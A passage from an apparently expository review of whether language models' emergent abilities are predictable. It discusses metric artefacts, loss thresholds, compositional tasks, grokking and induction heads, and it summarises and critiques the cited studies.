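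Edit distance can also improve for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic. An answer of the wrong length requires extra edits, so a model that learns to write the right number of digits will score better even if the digits are wrong.

### The claimed abilities in BIG-bench

The outputs of most other model families weren't public, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to the published scores. They started with BIG-bench's own measure of suddenness, which divides the total rise in a score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% give a value of 4, while scores of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 50% give 49. Of the 39 metrics they counted in BIG-bench, at most five showed possible emergence on any task. Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities involved four metrics, and more than 92% of the claims used either exact string match or multiple-choice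 grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise.

If abilities emerged whatever the metric, jumps should appear under many kinds of metric. But the 92% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics in the first place. Several of the other 37 metrics measure things like gender bias, where nobody would look for an emergent ability. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some of the jumps could be flukes, given the number of possible combinations of task, metric and model family. They put that number at around a million, but their figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

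The most common metric among the claims of emergence was multiple-choice grade. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so the jump can't come from multiplying the probabilities of getting each token right. The grade changes from wrong to right when the correct option becomes more probable than the most probable wrong one. A question may still require several skills, but partial credit for the answer doesn't measure them separately. Much of the claimed emergence could therefore result from the scoring without resulting from hidden components.

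To test this, the researchers replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct ones. They used LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs BIG-bench had published. The jumps in LaMDA's performance under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score.

### Jumps made to order

Researchers hadn't reported sudden abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce some through their choice of metric. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cut-off rose sharply at a particular size. They also trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify handwritten characters, and got a similar result. Accuracy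 on single images rose gradually with network size, but a jump appeared when a network had to label every image in a sequence correctly.

These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump where the underlying performance is smooth, but they can't show that scoring created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly don't deny that language models can have emergent abilities. They claim that the ones reported up to then may well have been a mirage.

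### The dispute over fair metrics

Partial credit often measures something users don't need. A company can't pay an invoice with four of its five digits right, and an attacker gains little from an exploit that almost works. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smooth substitute doesn't explain why exact success, which is what they care about, rises suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the task and the metric as separate choices, so testers can still use exact match. They advise testers who choose accuracy to collect enough data to measure it when it is low. That answers the complaint about usefulness, but users still face a capability that becomes useful all at once.

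Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, takes a middle position in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He compares a model to an athlete in training, whose jump height increases steadily while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. He accepts that many abrupt jumps in performance disappear under a different metric, but doesn't conclude that all emergence is a mirage. Reasoning tasks require many successes in a row, and one error can make all the later steps wrong, so the requirement to get everything right comes from the task itself, not the scoring. Barak adds that we may not know how to break a complex task into simple, predictable parts until someone has solved it. We might then be unable to predict which new tasks a model could do with ten times the computing power, even if we could forecast its loss precisely.

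CSET's complaint that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after seeing the jumps is partly unfair to Schaeffer and colleagues. BIG-bench already used the Brier score, token edit distance adapts a standard measure, and their formula gives a reason to expect a smoother curve from token edit distance. But all their language-model tests used existing models and examined jumps that others had already reported. They never used small models to forecast a larger one's performance, so their results bear on whether the rise is gradual but provide little evidence on whether it can be forecast.

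### A floor that remains under continuous metrics

An experiment by Du and colleagues is the most direct challenge to the claim that continuous metrics remove the jumps. They plotted test scores against pre-training loss for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, which they trained on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU (English exam questions in 57 subjects), C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

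For the two exams, Du and colleagues also plotted the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. Neither measure got better than guessing until the point where accuracy did. They think the four late tasks are harder than the others. The question format doesn't explain the delay, since scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the beginning.

Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat until the loss fell below 2.2, then rose gradually rather than jumping. The flat scores make it hard to get a warning, because a model just short of the threshold looks the same on these metrics as one that is far from it. The threshold was at the same loss for all three model sizes, so although the first crossing would come as a surprise, a developer who has crossed it once can forecast when another model trained on the same data will cross it.

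Du and colleagues also dispute the Brier scores from LaMDA. Suppose that the right answers to four-option questions are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A model that always puts all its probability on A gets a Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), and one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. So on such a test, an improvement is meaningful only below 0.75. Du and colleagues think only the largest LaMDA model beat this kind of baseline on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted, in which case the sudden jump would reappear. But Du and colleagues had to guess how the plotted scores were scaled, so this argument is less secure than their own experiment.

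They make a related point about measuring loss on the correct option alone. A model may give more probability to both the right answer and the wrong ones, perhaps because it has learned what an answer looks like. So when a task offers a choice of answers, falling loss on the right answer, of the kind Wei and colleagues reported, is weak evidence of progress.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

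A year after the mirage paper, its three authors and six others arrived at much the same point from the other side. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual multiple-choice questions through five model families, and traced how a predictable quantity becomes an unpredictable score:

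1. The model assigns a probability to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. This probability tracks training compute closely.
2. The tester discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The result now depends on the wrong options too.
3. The tester marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the first probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling in step 2, the share fell to 40%, and marking answers right or wrong reduced it further.

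Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right, but if one of them has 0.6, it gets it wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting how probability moves among the wrong options as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on a wrong one could vary by several orders of magnitude. These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only if one of them was competing with the right answer.

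Switching to the Brier score didn't restore predictability, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. In the 2023 paper, the same metric had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. Together, the findings show that a metric can produce a smooth-looking curve for a whole test and still be a poor basis for forecasting. The 2024 paper suggests modelling the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but leaves open whether anyone can do this accurately.

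### Success rates too small for an ordinary test

Hu and colleagues still scored each answer as pass or fail, but measured the pass rate much more finely. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one passes or the attempts reach a limit of around 100,000, then divides passes by attempts. It works only where guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple-choice questions.

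They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and predicted the largest model's scores from the smaller ones. If accuracy follows the formula in the mirage paper, a plot of log(−log P) against log N, where P is the success rate, is a straight line that one can extend. Their most refined predictions, which fitted each question separately and used loss to help with the hardest ones, came out as follows:

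| Task | Series | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 1 | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval | 2 | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding | 2 | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | 2 | 0.311% | 0.261% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the result in the first row, an error of 0.05%, but their Emoji Movie prediction was 19% too high. An ordinary test would have given scores close to zero on the last two tasks at every model size. With PassUntil, they could measure enough of a trend on those tasks to extrapolate it. The extrapolation was short, from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters, and the highest score was 6%. Whether the method could have forecast a climb to 80% is unknown.

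Some tasks didn't follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks, with 20 questions each, in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster and faster relative to the formula as models got bigger. The other three lacked usable measurements for the smallest models. GPT-3's three-digit addition scores accelerate in the same way above 6.7 billion parameters, unless the scores below 1% come from lucky guesses.

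Hu and colleagues prove that the need for several steps can't fully explain the faster growth on these tasks. If the success rate on each step follows the formula with its own exponent, then success on the whole task grows *more slowly* than the formula as models get bigger. Suppose that each doubling in size halves the expected failures on one step but cuts those on another by only a tenth. At first most failures come from the step that is improving quickly, so the total falls fast. Once that step is reliable, most of the remaining failures come from the other step, so the total falls slowly. Faster growth therefore requires something else, such as steps whose own improvement speeds up.

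Hu and colleagues suggest that a network contains more than one mechanism for a task. In their account, a weak mechanism that improves slowly produces the early successes, until one that started lower but improves faster overtakes it. A curve with two such mechanisms fitted the data better than the straight line, but it also has more adjustable numbers, and they call their check superficial. If they are right, early progress can come from a mechanism that contributes little to the later competence, and extending the early trend will give too low a forecast.

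### How often scores rise smoothly

The results above cover a few well-known tasks, mostly chosen because their scores had jumped. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common irregular curves are in an ordinary collection of tasks. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, 18 (39%) had scores that followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the pre-training loss.

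Lourie and colleagues sort the other 61% of tasks into five groups: those where bigger models did worse, those where scores changed direction, those with too much noise, those with no trend, and "breakthrough" tasks, where an S-shaped curve fitted better. Only breakthrough tasks resemble the jumps that the component argument is meant to explain. But the other irregularities matter just as much for forecasting from component scores, because a component test may itself not scale smoothly.

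Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers test. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training sets looked better. The 39% figure therefore applies to one set of models and tests. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and allow that better methods may make scores more predictable.

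Later work has looked for better predictors but hasn't overturned the result. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes extrapolation to specific tasks as a challenge, even with carefully constructed metrics, and proposes replacing fixed formulas with a neural network that learns to forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites the 39% and concludes that good metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. It presents pre-training loss as more promising, based on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which loss corresponded to capability across changes in model size, architecture and tokeniser, as long as the training data stayed the same. This agrees with Du and colleagues' findings within a single training corpus. The relationship helps a developer who keeps the same data from one model to the next, but it wouldn't let an outsider compare models from different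 companies.

### Digits and skills

Re-scoring uses answers that models have already given. It can show that a wrong answer was nearly right. But the tokens of an answer are a different kind of component from the skills the task requires, so a score for each digit may not show which skill is missing.

Partial credit can give the same score to a program that lacks a skill and one that is merely unreliable. A program that adds each column of two random four-digit numbers (allowing leading zeros) but never carries gets about 64% of the last four digits right and 9% of the whole sums. A program that adds perfectly but then garbles 36% of those digits at random gets the same score per digit. The first program will keep failing sums that need carrying until it can carry, while the second already has every skill it needs. To tell them apart, a tester has to set new problems, such as sums that need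 no carrying. The first program would get all of these right, and the second would do no better than before.

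## Experiments with composite tasks built from known components

Nobody has a complete list of the skills that a real task requires, so a model that has every listed skill and still fails may lack a skill that isn't on the list. Researchers can avoid this problem by building composite tasks from simple skills that they choose in advance and test separately throughout training. If they also control the training data, they can exclude examples that combine those skills, so that a model can't succeed on the composite task from memory.

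### Learning to draw a small blue triangle

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* describes an early experiment of this kind with a diffusion model, a type of network that produces images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a single circle or triangle, which was either red or blue and either large or small. The training images included only four of the eight possible combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The model therefore saw triangles, blue objects and small objects, but never two of those properties together. Three of the four missing combinations have two of these properties (a small blue circle, for example), and the fourth, a small blue triangle, has all three.

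Throughout training, the researchers had the model generate images of every kind and used simple classifiers to judge their shape, colour and size. The model learned the familiar kinds first, then the ones with two changed properties, and the small blue triangle last. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the fourth pass through the training data, but objects came out mostly red until about the tenth, because red was the more common colour in the training images. Around the twentieth pass, the model began to use blue for unfamiliar kinds with two changed properties. The score for small blue triangles rose suddenly around the fortieth pass.

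That score was the product of the probabilities that the classifiers gave to the right shape, colour and size. The experiment couldn't test the product rule, because the rule was part of the metric, but it could show whether each component improved gradually. The colour score didn't on requests for a small blue triangle, where it stayed low until the final stage of training. Adding the three scores instead of multiplying them gave a smooth curve, which the paper calls deceptive.

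Colour may not have been the missing skill, because the colour score came from the composite images. While the model was still drawing small triangles in red, it could already draw large blue circles, which were in its training data. A tester who checked colour on familiar objects would have found the skill in place and expected the model to draw small blue triangles immediately. But the model couldn't yet use blue on a small triangle.

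The choice of training images affected which skills the model could separate. With one set, it learned to associate small size with triangles, so it drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on extra examples didn't correct this. The model learned combinations in a less tidy order from photographs of celebrities, where the properties were gender, smile and hair colour, than it did from shapes. It learned one unfamiliar combination before the familiar ones.

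### Chained tasks in language models

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary language models, whose training data they could not control. To go with their 38 composite tasks, they wrote 53 simple ones, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital. In one composite, the model must translate a Spanish word into English and spell it backwards, so "hola" becomes "olleh". They tested models from four openly available families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about twenty checkpoints each.

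In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite emerged no earlier than either of its components, as expected. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three before both. That is a clear tendency, but if the tests measured skills that the composites require, there should have been almost no exceptions. The paper doesn't explain how it gets 76 cases from 38 composites and several models.

Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation, and then many harder and composite tasks. Liu and colleagues measured this similarity by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though the model families had different training data.

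This agreement depends on how one dates the emergence of a skill. The 0.81 comes from dating each skill to the first checkpoint at which a model gets 80% of answers right. In a separate comparison of 36 pairs, a fixed threshold of 50% gave an average correlation of 0.86, while a threshold of half each model's best score gave 0.53. Liu and colleagues suggest that the relative threshold is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. But the fixed threshold may exaggerate agreement. Tasks that a model never learned were all tied for last in its order, so when two models failed the same hard tasks, that counted as agreement.

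A reliable order would let a developer look up which skills usually come next, but not predict from it how soon they will appear or how steeply they will improve. Liu and colleagues also scored every task by exact match, including the simple ones, so a jump in one of their component curves could result from the scoring.

They tried to predict whole training curves. For each task, they extracted a function vector, a summary of the network's internal activity while it performs that task. They then predicted a composite task's curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. When the similar tasks included other composites, the predicted accuracy was off by about 0.105 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.240 when they used only simple tasks.

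The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves fell much less, from an average of about 0.75 to 0.69. Correlation does not depend on a curve's height, so the simple tasks apparently provided most of the information needed to predict when a composite would improve, but not how good the model would become at it. Liu and colleagues call the difference a composition bottleneck.

These predictions aren't advance forecasts. Liu and colleagues built the function vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so a task has no vector until the model can sometimes do it. They also left out tasks whose scores barely changed during training. Most of these involved spelling something backwards, and the models scored close to zero on them throughout. A tester would most want predictions for composites that stay near zero.

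### An audit of the released training curves

Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, reanalysed Liu and colleagues' public curves, which cover four models. The main analysis uses 29 tasks with 46 links between a composite and one of its components. The paper is a single-author preprint, mostly about a separate theory of scaling, so its conclusions need independent confirmation. But the data and scripts are public, so the conclusions are easy to check.

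A component emerged no later than its composite in 63 to 69% of Wang's comparisons, close to the original 71%. But when Wang excluded ties, the component came first in only 25 to 28% of the rest. These figures imply that both tasks crossed the threshold at the same checkpoint in roughly half of all comparisons. Liu and colleagues' hypothesis allows for ties, but a tie gives a tester no advance notice, at least with checkpoints this far apart.

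Most of the cases where the composite came first seem to result from badly matched tests. At one checkpoint, an OLMo-2 model scored 81% on finding a first letter and capitalising it, but only 7% on finding a first letter. A model that can do the combined task must be able to find the letter, so the simple test understated its ability. Wang attributes such results to simple tests that are stricter about the form of the answer. In the examples that Liu and colleagues list, the simple test also uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words. All three of their cases in which a composite beat both its components involved this first-letter test.

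Six of the 20 composite tasks Wang analysed weren't really composite, because one of the operations never changed the answer, as when the task is to reverse a single character. The result also depended on how Wang dated each skill. The component came first in 62% of untied comparisons when tasks were ranked by their average score over all of training, and in 25% when they were ranked by the moment of steepest improvement.

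Wang also examined why different models learn the tasks in a similar order. If dependence between skills explains it, the order should be more consistent across models for a composite and its own component than for the same composite and an unrelated simple task. When order was measured by average score over training, agreement between models was only 3 percentage points higher for a composite and its own component, and the range of uncertainty included zero. When order was measured by steepest improvement, agreement was 7 points lower. The common order may therefore mostly reflect that simple tasks are easier than composite ones. This is weak evidence against dependence, though, because agreement on the first measure was between 86 and 91% for both kinds of pair, which left little room for a difference.

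### Models that have the parts and fail the whole

In these experiments, models often learned the composite task at the same time as its components or soon after. In other studies, models can do the components but not the composite task. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022. In their study, a model can answer the separate parts of a question but not the question that combines them.

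*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) tests models on pairs of school mathematics questions in which the answer to the first supplies a number in the second. To allow for ordinary mistakes on the individual questions, the paper multiplies a model's accuracy on the first questions by its accuracy on the second, each asked separately. This gives the expected score on the pairs, and the paper counts only the difference from it as a reasoning gap. Some cheaper models did about as well as others on the original questions but much worse on the pairs.

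It's easy to overstate the gap between component and end-to-end accuracy without correcting for the number of components a task needs. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) had models work out a hidden string, such as a likely password, from facts scattered across several documents. Three models found between 82 and 92% of the relevant facts but solved 20, 53 and 80% of the puzzles, and Steele and Katz conclude that the bottleneck is combining the facts. But if each puzzle needs three facts, and a model finds or misses each one independently, the three models would solve at most 55, 71 and 79%, so the best model has no shortfall. With 15 puzzles per model, only the weakest model's shortfall is clearly larger than chance would explain.

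A model can also get a part right once by luck. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, addressed this by asking about each fact in several wordings, and again as a separate sub-question. They counted a failure to combine only if the model had got every part right every time. Most of their questions concerned dates and the order of events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. Three models with similar knowledge of the individual facts gave very different results when they had to combine two of them:

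| Model | Reliability on single facts | Failures to combine two known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 3 of 25 |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0% | 9 of 19 |

These samples are small, and the models differ in both their original and later training, so the table can't show what caused the difference. In a more controlled experiment, Yu and colleagues also gave copies of Qwen2.5 extra training on questions that combine several facts. The failure rate on four-fact questions fell by 45 to 62 percentage points, while reliability on single facts changed by only 1 to 3. Almost all of the improvement was therefore in combining facts the model could already recall.

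When Yu and colleagues let models write out their reasoning, the rate at which the models failed to combine known facts fell to between a third and a fifth of its previous level. A model that writes out its steps can put down the first fact and read it back while it works on the second, instead of having to retrieve and combine both in the internal computation that produces the answer. Yu and colleagues cite work by Biran and colleagues (2024), in which models had both facts available internally but processed the second too late. They also cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that success at combining known facts internally varied greatly with the kind of thing the facts were about.

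Models can fail even when they have space to write at length. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, introduced a test called OracleLadder, which breaks 354 mathematics problems into milestones. They gave six models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, each milestone as a separate problem, then the full problem with increasing help. The most help was a list of the milestones with the correct answer to each. On 33 to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, a model solved each milestone at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem at any level of help. Removing suspected grading errors lowered the range to 24 to 37%.

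The researchers selected problems on which an 8-billion-parameter model had solved the milestones but failed the whole. A large gap was therefore to be expected, and these percentages don't apply to mathematics problems in general. The researchers also couldn't test the last step of each problem separately, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. A model with all the earlier answers may fail because it can't do that last step, which is an ordinary component of the task. Some milestone lists also omitted a step that the solution needed.

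The researchers rechecked 18 problems that they had classified as real failures of combination, and found both genuine failures and false ones. They gave the problems, with the milestone answers, to a different 8-billion-parameter model. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts, and five of the 18 had faulty reference answers. But on one problem, the model solved both milestones separately every time, yet failed all eight attempts at the full problem when given both answers. A 20-billion-parameter model solved that problem six times out of eight with the same help.

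On ten programming problems, models succeeded in 6.5% of attempts without help, 41% with a list of milestones, and 89% with working code for the parts. They could usually assemble a program once they had the parts, so their failures on the full task alone would have been misleading about which abilities they lacked.

### Combination as a component

A defender of the component argument can reply that the ability to combine skills is itself a component, and that testers have left it off the list. The product rule then becomes

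P = c × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

where c stands for success at combining the parts. In this version, the robots described earlier did badly on whole tasks because c was low, and the argument survives.

The revised argument can't be tested if c is whatever number makes the equation balance, because a low c would then explain any failure on the whole task, and a jump in c would explain any jump in performance. Testing the argument requires measuring c without running the whole task, then checking whether c improves gradually and before whole-task performance does.

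There is good evidence that c measures something real, because researchers have changed models' success at combining components while the components stayed almost the same. Extra training reduced Qwen2.5's failures without much changing its knowledge of single facts, and written reasoning helped models combine facts they already knew.

But a model doesn't have a single value of c. On questions that required four facts, Qwen3 failed 38% of the time when it had to step forward from one event to the next, and 93% of the time when it had to rank events. These two types had only 13 and 14 questions, but such a large difference is unlikely to be chance. The extra training on questions of a given length also carried over only weakly to longer ones. A tester would therefore need to measure c for a particular kind of combination at a particular length. A test that specific is nearly the whole task,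 and may give little more warning than the task itself.

The value of c also depends on how the tester divides the task. If the division is coarse, failing at an unlisted step looks like failing to combine the listed ones, and a finer division may reveal the missing step. When a second AI model wrote the milestone lists for OracleLadder, the diagnosis of where the tested model's reasoning failed stayed the same on only 22 of 39 problems. The second set of lists had more milestones, and the tested model was less likely to solve all of them.

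A middle course is to measure how well models combine skills on tasks that are easier than the one of interest. In Skill-Mix, a test that Arora and Goyal helped to develop, models must combine a chosen number of language skills in new ways. A tester can raise that number while keeping the skills familiar. Liu and colleagues' predictions offer some support for this approach, since adding other composite tasks to the simple ones more than halved the error. The composites evidently shared something that the simple tasks lacked, but it may have been something narrow, because many of them were closely related, such as translating into French and capitalising the result, and doing the same in Spanish.

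None of these studies tracked the ability to combine skills closely enough through a language model's training to show whether it improves gradually. The nearest evidence is that the image model learned to draw the small blue triangle suddenly, well after it could draw the familiar objects. Changing how a finished model is used, such as letting it write out its reasoning, can also raise c at once. Whole-task success can then jump even though no component on the tester's list has improved.

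## Whether the components themselves appear suddenly during training

The evidence so far comes from scoring models' outputs, but researchers can also measure the mechanisms inside a network at successive checkpoints. If these mechanisms grow steadily while the test score stays flat, the component argument also applies to them, and measuring them could give warning of a sudden improvement that no test of the network's answers would. Two influential studies of small networks found such steady growth. Later work on language models has found many mechanisms that seem to form abruptly.

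### Hidden progress on a parity task

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained small networks on a task in which partial knowledge does not improve accuracy. Each example is a random string of n bits, and the network must say whether k particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones, without being told which bits matter. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets. A network that relies on two of the right bits and one wrong one still gets only half the answers right, the same as guessing, because the right bit it ignores is equally likely to make the count odd or even.

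Accuracy stayed close to 50% for most of training, then quickly rose to 100%. The loss was flat while accuracy was near 50%, so a continuous metric wouldn't have shown any progress either.

Training does not appear to have been trying sets of bits at random until it hit the right one. A random search would have succeeded almost immediately in some runs, but none of the million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's starting weights (its parameters before training), and much less on which examples it then saw. Making the network wider would give a random search more chances to succeed, but the extra width stopped helping beyond a certain point.

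Barak and colleagues found a different mechanism. Each training step adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss on the latest examples. From the first step, the adjustments to weights on relevant bits are slightly larger, on average, than the others. The difference is too small to affect the answers at first, but it accumulates. To measure progress, they tracked the furthest that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance rose throughout the flat period, in a way that distinguished these networks from ones trained on noise. An observer can calculate it without knowing which bits are relevant.

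For one simplified network, they could solve the equations of training. Suppose that three bits matter, and that the network knows that there is one in each third of the input. The weight on each relevant bit then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three weights start at 1 and have the value v at time t, this gives

dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t)

where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 when the network is perfect. The weights double by the halfway point, and are ten times their starting value after 90% of the time. Accuracy improves only when they are large enough to stand out from the combined effect of all the irrelevant weights. With 30,000 input bits, it stays below 51% for the first 97% of the time.

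In this example, the internal progress is smooth but accelerates. Extending v's average growth over the first half of training in a straight line would therefore overestimate the time needed to reach 51% accuracy by a factor of about 17. Someone who knew the equation could instead plot 1/v, which falls in a straight line to zero, and use two early measurements to predict when the jump would happen.

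The flat period depends on the network's design as well as the task. The error fell from the start in two of the network designs that Barak and colleagues tried, both fairly wide and with an unusual type of artificial neuron.

### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump in performance on unseen examples grokking.

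Nanda and colleagues analysed the finished network and worked out how it adds. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, combines the two angles with trigonometric identities, and compares the result with every possible answer. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It does this for five values of w, called frequencies, and adds the five waves, which reinforce one another only at the correct answer.

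This gave the researchers two progress measures. For restricted loss, they deleted everything from the network's output except the five frequencies and measured how well it still did. For excluded loss, they deleted only the five frequencies and measured performance on the training pairs. A network that relies on memorised answers should lose little from that second deletion, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies. Training went through three phases:

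| Passes through the data | Internal measures | Loss on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high: the network is memorising | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall: the rotation method takes over | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Restricted loss keeps falling and the weights shrink sharply: memorised answers disappear | Falls suddenly |

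The last phase depends on weight decay, a training rule that constantly pulls weights towards zero. This favours the rotation method, which needs smaller weights than a memorised list. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked this task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a later mathematical analysis of two-layer networks, also describes three stages, with weight decay removing the frequencies that the final solution doesn't need.

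Grokking clearly shows gradual internal progress before a sudden jump in test scores, but it doesn't fit the component argument well. The mechanism for adding was in place by the 9,400th pass, but the network still failed because memorised answers interfered with it. A tester who checked for each necessary mechanism would have found them all and expected the network to succeed.

This progress is also much easier to measure after training. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, and different networks may use different ones. They acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen. Their measures apply to one task, and even closely related tasks may need others. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that one measure of frequency structure tracks grokking well for modular addition,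 but modular multiplication needs a different one.

### Induction heads

Language models provide the best-known example of a mechanism that forms suddenly. Transformers contain attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the model reaches another "Ms", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. This takes two heads in different layers:

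1. A previous-token head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. "Okafor" now carries a record of "Ms".
2. The induction head looks for an earlier token whose record matches the current token. It finds "Okafor" and raises its probability.

The previous-token head is therefore a precursor in the strict sense, a measurable component that the later ability depends on. A one-layer transformer can't do both steps, and Olsson and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers.

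Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. In the same period, the models acquired most of their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall training loss.

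Experiments by Olsson and colleagues give stronger evidence than timing alone that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. When they altered the architecture in ways that changed when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Disabling the heads in small models also removed much of the ability. They describe their evidence for large models as correlational.

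Other abilities build on learning from context. GPT-3's addition scores, for example, came from prompts with fifty solved sums, which a model can use only if it can learn from context. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump in this ability, because it was measured by the loss, which is a continuous metric.

A mechanism that forms suddenly can still form at a predictable time. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal in-context learning task. They proved that training could change the model's weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these accounted for the formation of the induction head. The training time needed to form the head grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the time.

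### Jumps beneath a smooth loss

Apart from that early bump, a language model's training loss usually falls smoothly. As in the quantization model, the smooth curve could hide many sudden jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such jumps without deciding beforehand which skills to test.

They tracked the loss on each token separately and divided each change in the network's weights into movements along a set of perpendicular directions. This let them estimate how much movement in each direction had raised or lowered the loss on each token. They grouped together tokens whose loss changed at the same time and along the same direction, because those tokens probably depended on the same newly learned skill.

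In one test, a 9-million-parameter transformer learned three-digit addition. When the researchers grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched digit positions, and carries made up at most 51% of any group, about what one would expect by chance. When they split the loss by direction, one group was 97% carries. Someone tracking the loss on each digit of the answer would therefore have seen every position improve, but could have missed when the network learned to carry. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as using "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

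In the addition experiment, about 36% of the groups had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss had levelled off. This shows that many changes came late, but it is weaker evidence that they were sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve bends most sharply, and even a gently bending curve has such a moment. The evidence that the changes were sharp is a selection of plotted curves. A jump along one direction also needn't mean a jump in what the model can do, because movement along another direction may cancel it out.

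### Attention patterns in language models

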